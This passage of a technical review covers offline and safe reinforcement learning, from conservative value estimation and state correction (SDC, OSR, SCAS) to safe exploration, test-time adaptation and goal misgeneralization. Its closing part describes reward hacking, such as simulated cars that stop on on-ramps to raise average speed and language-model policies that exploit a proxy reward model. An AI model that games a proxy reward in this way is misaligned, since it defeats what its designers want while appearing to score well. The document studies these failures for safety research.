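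The update then carries the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, about 1.39 of the 1.54 reaches a state ten steps earlier. The error can also compound, because raising the estimate for a recorded action tends to raise the estimates for similar unrecorded ones. Suppose the policy always picks an unrecorded action whose estimate is 5% above the recorded one's. Each round of updates then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. Even with no reward, an initial estimate of 1 grows to about 48 after 100 rounds. Updates that used only recorded actions would have shrunk it to 0.37.

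In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reinforcement learner on recordings of simulated robots, and the learner's value estimates diverged early in training.

One common remedy is to lower the estimates directly. Conservative Q-learning (CQL, 2020) adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of the policy's own actions and raises those of recorded actions. The other common remedy is to restrict the policy.

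### Matching the data, or only staying inside it

Suppose human drivers at a junction took a long detour 90% of the time and a shortcut 10% of the time. The detour is worth 0.2 and the shortcut 1. Nobody drove across the lawn, which has a true value of −1 but an estimated value of 2 from the value network. The designer has fitted a model of the drivers' behaviour that, like most such models, gives the untried action a small probability, here 0.1%. The table shows what the robot does if it maximises estimated value under different rules.

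| Rule | Detour | Shortcut | Lawn | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.28 |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |
| KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0.38 |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 18% | 52% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Only actions with a modelled probability of at least 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

A tight KL limit keeps the robot off the lawn, but it also keeps the robot on the detour, because the drivers usually made that poor choice. Always taking the shortcut would need a limit of 2.3 nats, which is loose enough that the robot also takes the lawn on 30% of its trips and does worse than the drivers. The last rule only requires an action to be within the *support* of the behaviour policy, meaning the set of actions that the policy takes with a probability above some reasonable threshold. If the drivers took the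 shortcut often enough to pass that threshold, it doesn't matter how often they took it.

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduced TD3+BC, a popular method that matches behaviour even more simply. It trains the policy to maximise estimated value minus the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The policy outputs a single action per state, so the squared distance alone pulls it towards the average of the recorded actions. If some drivers steered left round a pillar and others steered right, the average action could steer the car into the pillar.

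*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced SPOT, which applies a support constraint to continuous actions. SPOT fits a generative model of the recorded actions and adds w · ln(modelled density) to an action's estimated value, which is a softer constraint than a strict threshold. At the junction, the robot picks the shortcut only if w is between about 0.22 and 0.36. It crosses the lawn if w is smaller and goes back to the detour if w is larger. So a support constraint also needs a well-chosen setting, and its result depends on how much probability the fitted model assigns to actions that were never recorded.

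Both approaches compare actions at the robot's current state. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced PRDC, which instead measures the distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair anywhere in the data:

d(s, a) = min over recorded pairs (ŝ, â) of ‖(b·s, a) − (b·ŝ, â)‖.

The shortcut is still close to the data if nobody took it from exactly this spot but one driver took it from half a metre back. The number b sets how much a difference in position counts. With a very large b, only records from almost the same state matter, and the robot copies what happened there. With b near zero, any recorded action is acceptable anywhere, so the robot could drive at the edge of a kerb at the full speed a driver used in a corridor.

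### Steering back to recorded states

A robot may start in an unfamiliar state, or wind or a passer-by may push it into one. Training updates the policy only at recorded states, so the policy has not learned how to return to them.

*State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy, SDC, that later methods built on. SDC adds a little random noise to a recorded state s to produce an unfamiliar state ŝ. One network predicts where the policy's action would take the robot from ŝ, and another predicts where the recorded behaviour would have taken it from s. SDC trains the policy to keep the gap between the two predictions below a limit, while CQL holds down the value estimates. In effect, a robot nudged towards the kerb learns to rejoin the path it would have been on.

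The usual benchmark, D4RL, scores a policy so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, Halfcheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with recordings that range from random to expert behaviour. Unfamiliar states are hard to avoid even in these tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that each Halfcheetah episode starts from 17 randomly drawn numbers, while a dataset of a million steps contains only about 1,000 starting states.

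SDC averaged 70.2 over 15 of these datasets, compared with 66.5 for CQL, which is roughly the same method without state correction. SDC raised one Hopper score from 58.0 to 91.3 but lowered one Walker2d score from 153.9 to 108.3. When Zhang and colleagues mixed expert recordings with random ones, which made up 50% to 90% of the data, SDC beat CQL on 13 of 15 mixtures.

None of those tests disturbed the robot. The paper tested recovery directly on a small continuous map, where all recorded runs started at a height of 0.8 or below and all tests started between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC learned to rejoin the recorded paths and go around an obstacle to the goal. CQL and BEAR, another method that constrains actions, mostly failed.

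A year later, Jiang, Yao and Tan's *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced the prediction of next states with an *inverse dynamics model*, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. Their method, OSR, uses this model to estimate which action would lead from the noisy state ŝ to the recorded next state s′, and trains the policy to give that action high probability. This avoids predicting every detail of the next state, which is hard for complicated robots.

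One weakness of OSR is that it trains the inverse model by labelling each noisy state with the action the driver took from the original state. If a driver went straight along the middle of the pavement, the noisy copy a few centimetres to the left also gets the label "straight", although the robot would have to steer right to reach the same place. The error is small when the noise is small, so the method makes most sense for small deviations.

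Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by adding random noise to the robot's actions for 5, 10 or 20 steps. With 20 noisy steps, policies trained on a mix of medium-quality and expert data changed as follows:

| Simulated robot | CQL (no correction) | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

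With 5 noisy steps, SDC and OSR lost less than 3 points on every robot. The ordering in the table is clear, but CQL's losses are surprisingly large. The stated noise has a magnitude of 0.001, and these robots' actions range from −1 to 1. It is hard to see how 20 such small disturbances could halve a score, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Returning to the good states: SCAS

Some recorded states are undesirable. If half the recordings show a robot stuck in a hedge, a policy that returns to any familiar state may steer the robot back into the hedge. Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, therefore steers the policy toward recorded states with high values.

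Let N(s′|s) be how often state s′ follows s in the data, and let V(s) be the estimated value of s under the current policy. SCAS aims for the distribution

N*(s′|s) = N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reward-tilted formula for KL-penalised training, with next states in place of actions and 1/α in place of β. The policy should make the next state after a noisy state ŝ follow N*, and SCAS measures the mismatch by KL divergence. Z(s) is hard to estimate, so Mao and colleagues replace it with exp(αV(s)). They also use a network M that predicts a single next state, which turns the KL divergence into a squared distance. The policy then maximises

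J(π) = (1 − λ) · E[Q(s, π(s))] − λ · E[exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²].

The first average is over recorded states s, and the second is over recorded steps from s to s′ and noisy copies ŝ of s. The paper prints the second term without its minus sign, but maximising J requires one. The squared distance is zero when the policy's action at ŝ would take the robot exactly to s′. The exponential sets how much each recorded step counts. With the paper's α = 5, a step that raised the value by 0.2 counts 7.4 times as much as one that lowered it by 0.2. The weight λ is 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, and SCAS caps the exponential at 50.

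The same term also discourages unrecorded actions. Mao and colleagues proved that if the world is deterministic and ŝ = s, the policy that best satisfies the second term gives each action a probability proportional to its recorded frequency times exp(αV(next state)), so unrecorded actions get zero probability. The proof models the world as a table of only recorded transitions, whereas a neural network predicts a next state for every action and could wrongly predict that an unrecorded one leads to a familiar state. In the experiments, though, SCAS's value estimates stayed close to the returns its policies earned. The estimates of SDC and OSR diverged when Mao and colleagues removed the CQL penalty that both methods rely on.

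Adding the SCAS term to existing methods raised their average scores on nine locomotion datasets:

| Method | Without the SCAS term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 75.4 | 83.9 |
| IQL, which learns values only from recorded actions | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 77.0 |

SCAS alone averaged 85.0. About three quarters of the gain for CQL and IQL came from Hopper. The gain for TD3+BC came entirely from Hopper, since the score fell on all six datasets for the other two robots. The correction may therefore help mainly robots that fall over easily, such as the one-legged Hopper.

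To test recovery, Mao and colleagues added noise with a magnitude of 0.5 to the actions for a varying number of steps, a far stronger disturbance than OSR's. SCAS outperformed SDC, CQL and TD3+BC at every level. In a more direct test of unfamiliar states, they deleted every recorded step in a maze that touched a rectangle covering a quarter of the map, then started the robot inside that rectangle. SCAS got out in an average of 22.8 steps and IQL in 37.7. SCAS had trained on noise of only 0.3% of a typical state variable's standard deviation, so its ability to escape such a large region missing from the data must come mostly from how its networks generalise.

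Whether SCAS or OSR scores higher depends on who ran OSR. On the 12 locomotion datasets that both papers use, SCAS totals 810.1, while OSR totals 830.1 in the scores Jiang and colleagues published and 606.7 in Mao and colleagues' rerun. Mao and colleagues used the official code and tuned it as the OSR paper specifies, so the gap of more than 220 points shows how easily such rankings can change. The results for SDC were much closer, at 714.6 in the rerun and 725.9 in the original.

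### Lyapunov density models in simulation

SDC, OSR and SCAS look one step ahead, whereas the Lyapunov density model scores each action by the least familiar point in the trajectory that follows. Kang and colleagues used three simulated tasks to compare it with simpler constraints. The tasks were to move a one-legged hopper to a given position, land a lunar lander on a given pad, and keep a diabetes patient's blood glucose near 140 by choosing insulin doses.

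In each task, the controller used a learned world model to predict the results of 1,024 random actions (8,000 for the lander). It discarded those that violated the constraint and took the one with the best predicted result. If none passed, a separate policy chose the most familiar option it could. The constraint was based on the Lyapunov density model, a plain density model, or disagreement among five learned world models. A fourth version of the controller had no constraint.

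The Lyapunov density model earned the highest average reward on all three tasks, both with each method's best threshold and with results summed over all thresholds. Without a constraint, the controller rarely succeeded, because it chose actions whose results its model had predicted wrongly. With a loose threshold the hopper fell over, and with a strict one it stood still, which is very familiar behaviour but doesn't bring it closer to the goal. It reached the goal only with thresholds in between.

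Two details of the design favoured the Lyapunov density model. First, the controller planned only one step ahead, where a plain density constraint is most short-sighted. Second, Kang and colleagues marked the recorded falls and crashes as extremely rare when they trained the Lyapunov density model for the hopper and the lander. The plain density constraint seems to have used the unaltered densities, so part of the advantage may come from this added information about which states are dangerous. The Lyapunov density model still did best on the glucose task, where it had no such information.

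### Offline methods in 2026

Most of these scores are now out of date. Newer methods use policies that can represent several distinct good actions in one state. Some are slow because they build each action through many small refinements, as image generators do. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) gets similar flexibility from a single pass through a network.

For each recorded state, their policy generates 32 candidate actions from random noise. Training pulls every candidate towards the recorded action and pushes the candidates away from one another, so they don't all collapse onto one point. The value network also pulls them towards actions with high estimated values. The candidates can gather on either side of the pillar.

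| Benchmark | IQL (2021) | ReBRAC (2023) | FQL (2025) | Drift Q-Learning (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, 27 tasks | 64 | 76 | 66 | 72 |
| OGBench, 50 harder tasks | 23 | 31 | 44 | 54 |

Progress has been substantial on OGBench, which consists of long mazes and object manipulation. In its giant maze, Drift Q-Learning succeeds 60% of the time, ReBRAC 26% and FQL 9%. ReBRAC, essentially a refined version of TD3+BC, still leads on the older D4RL tasks. SCAS's published average on the nine locomotion datasets is also higher than Drift Q-Learning's (85 to 81), but Drift Q-Learning does much better in D4RL's mazes (84 to 68). The Drift Q-Learning paper cites other fast methods from 2026 but doesn't compare against them, so it's unclear from these numbers which method was best, even as of June.

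This progress addresses only part of the problem for a robot in unfamiliar conditions. Drift Q-Learning constrains actions but has no mechanism for returning to recorded states. Houssaini and colleagues tested its robustness by replacing 20% to 40% of the actions during data collection with random ones, which makes the training data worse but leaves the test conditions unchanged. Drift Q-Learning did best at every level on a cube-moving task. In a maze, ReBRAC did better at lower levels, and Drift Q-Learning did better at 40%.

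The weight that keeps the policy near the data also varied from 3 to 5,000 depending on the task. Houssaini and colleagues call it the method's most important setting and recommend tuning it for each environment. In a simulator, researchers can try several values and keep the best. A company that has only logs from its delivery robot can't do this without running some badly tuned versions on the street. SCAS used the same settings for every dataset, which may matter more in practice than a few points of benchmark score.

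### What the simulated tests leave out

The method's designers chose every perturbation in these experiments. They moved the starting point slightly, added noise to actions for a few steps, or cut a hole in a map whose rules stayed the same. Of the five parts of an interaction that can change, these tests cover the start of an episode and how the hardware carries out actions. The robot's sensors and the physics of its world stayed as they were in the recordings. On wet leaves, the learned dynamics model in SDC or SCAS would be wrong, and the policy could steer towards a familiar state that its action no longer reaches.

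The experiments also treat the reward as correct, using it both to train the policy and to grade it. This matters most for SCAS, which uses estimated value to decide where to return. Suppose a few recorded drivers cut through traffic, and a faulty reward makes the estimated value of the road 0.5 higher than that of the pavement. With α = 5, SCAS gives steps into the road about 12 times the weight of otherwise equal steps along the pavement. The robot would then learn to recover into traffic when nudged, while still scoring very well on the benchmark and staying very close to recorded states.

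## Simulated control with further learning: adapting and exploring in changed conditions

A policy learned from fixed data can't correct itself when conditions change. An agent that keeps learning can test its estimates, but it has to do so in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, researchers have used earlier experience to guide this learning, but only some of them also count how often the agent does something dangerous.

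### One attempt in a changed world

Most reinforcement-learning experiments run in episodes, and when a simulated robot gets stuck, the simulator puts it back at the start. Nobody resets a delivery robot stuck behind a fallen branch. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls this harder setting *single-life reinforcement learning*. The agent has recordings and pretrained networks from the old environment, and it gets one long attempt at the same task in an altered environment.

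The obvious approach is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the old policy and value network on the new experience. But the old value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning draws the agent back to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues add a reward for returning to the *good* familiar states. Their method, Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), repeats four steps:

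1. The agent acts and stores the result alongside the old recordings.
2. A network called the discriminator learns to tell recorded states from states in the current attempt. For each state it outputs q, the estimated probability that the state came from the recordings.
3. In this training, each recorded state has a weight of exp(Q − b). Q is the state's estimated value in the old environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is the value of the agent's latest state. Recorded states that are better than the present one therefore count for more.
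4. The agent adds −ln(1 − q) to the task reward and updates its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the policy.

If a state has weight w and makes up a share p of the recordings and a share o of the current attempt, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs q = wp/(wp + o). The bonus is then ln(1 + wp/o), which is zero for a state that never occurs in the recordings. When p = o, the bonus is 0.97 for a state whose value is 0.5 above the current state's value and 0.47 for one whose value is 0.5 below. If the agent stays in one place, o rises and the bonus shrinks, which discourages it from settling in a familiar spot.

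Chen and colleagues ran each method ten times per task, with a limit of 200,000 steps. The table gives the number of successes.

| Task and change | Fine-tuning with SAC | Discriminator without value weights | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug that starts in a new place | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reach a point despite a new side wind | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Run a course with new hurdles | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet, after practice on each alone | 6 | 6 | 8 |
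| Total out of 40 | 19 | 26 | 35 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish 9 successes from 7, but the difference between the totals of 35 and 19 is unlikely to be due to chance. Almost half of that difference comes from the wind task, where the agent drifted away under fine-tuning but QWALE brought it back. Fine-tuning with a bonus for visiting new states succeeded only 15 times, so encouraging exploration did not work as well as pulling the agent towards familiar states.

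These results concern recovery more than safety. The setting assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, and Chen and colleagues modified the running robot so that it could get up after flipping over. They measured whether the agent finished and how quickly, so a run with many collisions still counted as a success if the agent eventually finished.

### Learning to get up again

The task reward can mislead an agent in an unfamiliar state. A walking robot that has never been on its back may learn to shuffle along upside down, because that earns a little reward for moving forward. In *SeRO*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) replace the task reward in unfamiliar states with a reward for getting closer to familiar ones.

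They judge familiarity from the old policy's uncertainty. The policy network processes the same state several times, with a different random part of it switched off each time, a technique called dropout. In familiar states the network's internal outputs should vary little between passes. Let xᵢ be the variance of output i divided by the largest variance seen in training. The *uncertainty distance* is

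d = Σ xᵢ² / Σ xᵢ.

With two outputs at 0.9 and 0.1, d is 0.82, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. One very uncertain output therefore still has a clear effect on d when several others are confident.

In an unfamiliar state, the agent's reward is −d for the next state, times a constant. In a familiar state it earns the ordinary task reward. Learning to get up could make the agent forget how to walk, so SeRO also penalises

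(1 − d) · KL(new policy‖original policy).

This penalty has 90% of its full strength at d = 0.1 but only 10% at d = 0.9, so the fallen robot is largely free to depart from the original policy's outputs.

Kim and colleagues trained four simulated robots for a million steps, always upright, and then started them upside down or lying on the floor. Without retraining, the two-legged HalfCheetah's average score fell from 11,896 to −635, and the four-legged Ant's fell from 5,555 to about 1. Retraining with SeRO brought all four robots back to roughly their original scores. Fine-tuning on the task reward failed on all four, although the Ant learned to move without turning over. Fine-tuning with zero reward in unfamiliar states did better but never fully restored the scores, and HalfCheetah never got back on its feet.

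In these tests the experimenters told the agent which states counted as familiar. SeRO did about as well when it classified states itself, using a threshold on d. A robot in the street would have to do this, because nobody would be there to label the states. The method covers only positions from which the robot can physically recover, and learning takes many attempts. HalfCheetah recovered by shaking its legs, hitting the floor and tumbling over, and a real machine might break while practising that.

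### Exploring under a safe controller

In some tasks, even one mistake is unacceptable. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of insulin dosing for a new patient. Doctors have an approximate model from other patients' records, but the new patient may respond differently. The paper's method, RL-AR, runs two policies side by side.

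The safe policy is a model predictive controller. It uses the approximate model to plan several steps ahead, finds the best plan that stays within the safety limits, carries out the first action and then plans again. The other policy is an ordinary SAC learner. The patient receives a blend of the two:

a = β(s) · a_safe + (1 − β(s)) · a_learner.

A small network outputs the weight β(s), which starts close to 1 in every state, so the blended action initially comes almost entirely from the safe controller. Training then adjusts β(s) to maximise the estimated long-run reward of the blended action. β(s) falls, possibly to zero, in states where the learner has become better than the controller.

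Tian and colleagues count a failure whenever the system leaves its safety limits. The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller plus an unrestricted learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
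| Constrained policy optimization | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The last two methods had no model of the system here, so the comparison is uneven. They failed less often when Tian and colleagues first trained them in the approximate model, but they still failed. The method in the third row gives a fairer comparison, because it starts from the same controller as RL-AR and differs mainly in how it lets the learner depart from that controller. RL-AR's safety did not lead to poor performance. Its final policies earned more reward than the safe controller on all four tasks, more than SAC on three, and about the same as SAC on the cart.

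No failures in 500 episodes per task is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. The theory doesn't rule out such failures. One theorem bounds the difference between the blend's return and the safe controller's in proportion to 1 − β(s), but the bound is also multiplied by the number of possible states, which is infinite in these systems. The method also doesn't count how often the agent has visited a state. β tends to stay high in rare states only because common states influence its network more. The value estimates that set β also overrate the learner's untested actions.

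Blending actions also works better for some tasks than others. The average of two insulin doses is usually a reasonable dose, but averaging a path to the left of a pillar with one to the right leads into the pillar.

The safe policy also depends on how accurate its model is. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated patient and saw failures only when both were at or below about three eighths of the model's values. The safe controller caused all of these failures because its model was badly wrong, and the failures stopped once the learner had adapted enough to correct it.

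An engineer who has no such model can train the safe policy instead. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a policy called the *guide* first trains in a laboratory or simulator where accidents do no harm. It receives a safety cost and a bonus for exploring, but no task reward, so it learns to explore widely without incurring much cost. The guide then collects the first experience on the real task. A second policy, the *student*, learns that task under a penalty for differing from the guide. The strength of the penalty depends on how safe the student currently is, and the guide's influence fades as training goes on. In simulated tests, students solved the new task faster than agents that learned from scratch or adapted a pretrained policy, without violating the safety constraint. That constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode,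 so it permits an occasional unsafe action.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is safe in the real task if the laboratory reproduces each action's expected safety cost and its cost limit is at least as strict. The theorem therefore applies when the goal changes, but not when the real task adds hazards. For example, a guide trained in corridors can safely help a student learn a new delivery route through the same corridors, but the theorem doesn't apply if the route includes a hazardous kerb that had no safety cost in the laboratory.

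*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) applies a similar idea to lane changes on a simulated highway. A teacher trained on one highway takes over from a student on another when the student's recent safety cost is too high. This can stop a run of dangerous manoeuvres, but only after some safety cost has built up.

### When the reference is sure of a guess

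Many reference policies come from demonstrations. For continuous actions such as steering, the network usually outputs a bell curve with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. If the new policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

KL(new‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the robot has learned to steer 5 degrees away from the reference's choice, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the reference's standard deviation is 10 degrees, the divergence is 1.9 nats. If the reference's standard deviation is 1 degree, the divergence rises to 12.5 nats, and at 0.1 degrees it is about 1,297 nats. When the reference's standard deviation is very small, the divergence can therefore outweigh the task reward.

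*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports that commonly used networks predict less variance away from the demonstrations than near them, although a sensible reference policy would do the opposite. On a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door, the predicted variance was small along the demonstrations and collapsed to almost zero away from them. Standard training doesn't prevent this because it fits the network only to recorded states. The KL penalty then forces the learner to copy the reference most exactly in states far from the demonstrations, where the reference is unreliable.

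Rudner and colleagues changed only the reference policy's variance and kept its average actions the same. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL term and the training gradients exploded, and the learner's returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller values caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance prevents the overflow, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the recorded ones and becomes less certain the less similar they are. In a test on the door task, every reference had the same average actions, which by themselves succeeded about 80% of the time. The learner reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from ordinary networks, including groups of networks and networks with dropout, it reached at most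 20% and then got worse.

This result casts some doubt on SeRO, which also relies on dropout. But SeRO only needs dropout to rank states roughly from familiar to unfamiliar, whereas a KL penalty needs it to give a variance of about the right size in every state.

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets. At 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, get similar behaviour from a neural network whose last layer passes the learned features through periodic functions with fixed random weights. Before training, the policy's distribution over actions is nearly uniform in every state. Imitation changes the distribution near the demonstrations but leaves it close to uniform far from them. The learner starts from this imitation policy, which is also the fixed reference for a KL penalty.

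Palenicek and colleagues tested XQCfD on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, mostly with 200 demonstrations each. Rival methods often lost the skills they had copied as soon as reinforcement learning began, and on some tasks they needed between 100,000 and a million interactions to recover them, while XQCfD lost little or nothing. Without the KL penalty, the learner forgot everything and never recovered on 6 of the 11 tasks. Imitation worked poorly on the other five, so there was less to lose. The special network clearly helped on six tasks. The strength of the penalty had to be chosen carefully, since a strong one preserved the copied skill but held back later improvement.

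All of these tests took place in the same simulated world as the demonstrations. The unfamiliar states were new because the demonstrators hadn't visited them, rather than because the lighting or friction had changed.

A more basic safety problem with a uniform reference is that it doesn't favour caution. In the original kerb example, where the reference usually waited, the robot trained at β = 5 cut through traffic 2.6% of the time. If the reference is uniform because its training data included no kerbs, it gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, and the same rewards and penalty make the robot cut through 55% of the time. A uniform reference leaves the learner free to explore, which a simulated hand needs to do to open a door. On a street, the robot would need another rule for when the reference gives no guidance, such as slowing down or calling for help.

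### Adapting without a reference policy

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, do without a reference policy altogether. Their method, TEMPO, adapts a walking policy while the robot is in use and receives no reward. It relies on the critic, the value network from the original training, which it leaves unchanged. Every 128 control steps, TEMPO makes one small adjustment to the policy so that its actions score higher on

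Q(o, a) + λ · H(o, a).

Here o is what the robot senses. The critic predicts a distribution of future reward, Q is the mean of that distribution, and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. TEMPO also stores recent moments that the critic rated as bad and trains mostly on those.

The entropy term guards against actions that look excellent only because the critic is overconfident, but it also rewards uncertainty. Suppose the critic assigns one action a value of 1.0 with certainty, and gives another equal probabilities of being worth 0.6 or 1.0. With the paper's λ of 0.5, the certain action scores 1.0, while the uncertain one scores 1.15 (a mean of 0.8 plus an entropy bonus of 0.35), so TEMPO moves towards the uncertain action. Conservative offline methods, which mark down actions missing from the data, would tend to move the policy away from it.

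Most of the trials are simulated. Alfarra and colleagues trained policies for two four-legged robots and a humanoid on flat ground, then added weights, made the floor slippery or covered it with rocks. TEMPO outperformed no adaptation in all the main tests. When they combined an added weight with difficult ground, the average return was 11.2 without adaptation, 12.3 when the policy simply followed the critic, and 14.1 with TEMPO. The memory contributed more to the gain than the entropy term did. When the robot returned to normal ground, its performance immediately matched the original policy's.

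TEMPO also had one physical trial, on a Unitree Go2 robot dog with weights attached to its lower legs. After four minutes of adaptation, the robot's average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, and it improved on all five commands. At the robot's control rate, four minutes allows fewer than 100 adjustments, which is probably too few for much drift, but nothing else in the method would limit drift over weeks of use. The scores measure how well the robot followed commands, so they provide little evidence of how TEMPO affects the risk of a rare but serious fall.

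TEMPO's success is consistent with the offline experiments in which value networks badly misjudged unfamiliar actions. A dog with a weight on its leg is still walking, in states not far from those in training, and each adjustment is tiny. The evidence supports relying on an old critic under those conditions, but it doesn't show that a critic trained on flat ground would assign low values to actions that lead off a cliff.

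### Changes that detectors miss

An agent can also switch from its policy to a fallback when conditions look unfamiliar. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a learned policy that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. The policy beat a simple hand-written rule on networks like those in training but often did worse than the rule on others. The researchers compared three triggers for switching to the rule: unusual network conditions, disagreement among five copies of the policy, and disagreement among five value networks. They tuned all three to perform equally well in familiar conditions, but in new conditions their performance could differ greatly.

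To avoid false alarms, the trigger for unusual conditions had to fire three times in a row. Each decision covers about four seconds of video, so a viewer might see a poor picture for about 12 seconds. That delay would be far too long for a robot approaching a kerb.

Some changes hardly seem unusual. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. Many agents ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. They had learned to reach the end of the level, which had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin. More varied training largely prevents this, but only if the designers know in advance what will change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within just the last fifth of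 the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the misguided agent hand the choice of its next action to a helper, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. They tested five triggers for this handover based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. They also tested an anomaly detector, which scored how far the current screen, or the agent's internal representation of it, was from those in training. They ran each version on 1,000 levels and compared triggers at equal handover rates.

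The agent did better with every trigger for requesting help than with no help. But the triggers based on action uncertainty mostly fired at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and rarely near the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than these triggers and about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking helps because some requests come early. An agent that spends 20 steps near the coin and asks at random on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once before passing it.

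To find out why the detectors did so badly, the team trained two more systems on the altered levels to decide when to ask. Designers couldn't do this for a change they hadn't foreseen. The system given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's network had probably never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough, so a detector that works from that representation can't tell that the coin has moved.

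Members of the team later found that a simple time limit, which makes the agent ask for help once it has spent a long time on a level without finishing it, did better than sophisticated detectors. The limit depends only on elapsed time, so it needs no representation of the coin. The agent still asks late, but in CoinRun that is usually early enough, because an agent that has run past the coin can go back for it. Asking late is riskier for a robot that has driven off a kerb, since it may be unable to get back.

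## Experiments with flawed rewards, in simulators and language models

Most of the simulated tests so far scored policies on the same reward they had learned from. To test for reward hacking, experimenters must train the policy on a proxy reward and score its behaviour on a true reward that training never used. In a simulator, they can write both rewards. For language models, a larger or more careful model usually stands in for the true reward, and policies can sometimes hack that model too.

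### Five tasks with two rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their theorem's advice, a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, on five tasks.

| Task | What the designers want | What the proxy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: drive a few automated cars among human drivers | Short commutes for everyone | High average speed |
| Pandemic: set the level of lockdown from test results | Few infections, light restrictions, low political cost | The same, without the political cost |
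| Glucose: choose insulin doses for diabetes patients | Healthy glucose levels | Low spending on insulin |
| Chatbot: answer questions | High scores from a large reward model | High scores from a small reward model |
| Tomatoes: water plants in a small grid world | Watered plants | Watered plants, or standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered |

All five proxies correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the team trained the automated cars to maximize average speed alone, the cars stopped on the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely and the average speed rose, while the drivers behind the automated cars waited indefinitely.

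Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in tasks this large, so the team estimated the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures with a discriminator like the one in QWALE, trained here to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. If it learns perfectly, its output d(s, a) is the logarithm of the new policy's occupancy divided by the reference's. The policy then trains on

proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · exp(d(s, a)),

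and the two training steps alternate. The second term is the rate at which λ√χ² grows as the policy visits that pair more often. With λ = 0.5 and χ² = 4, a pair that is as common as before costs 0.25, and one that has become 20 times as common costs 5.

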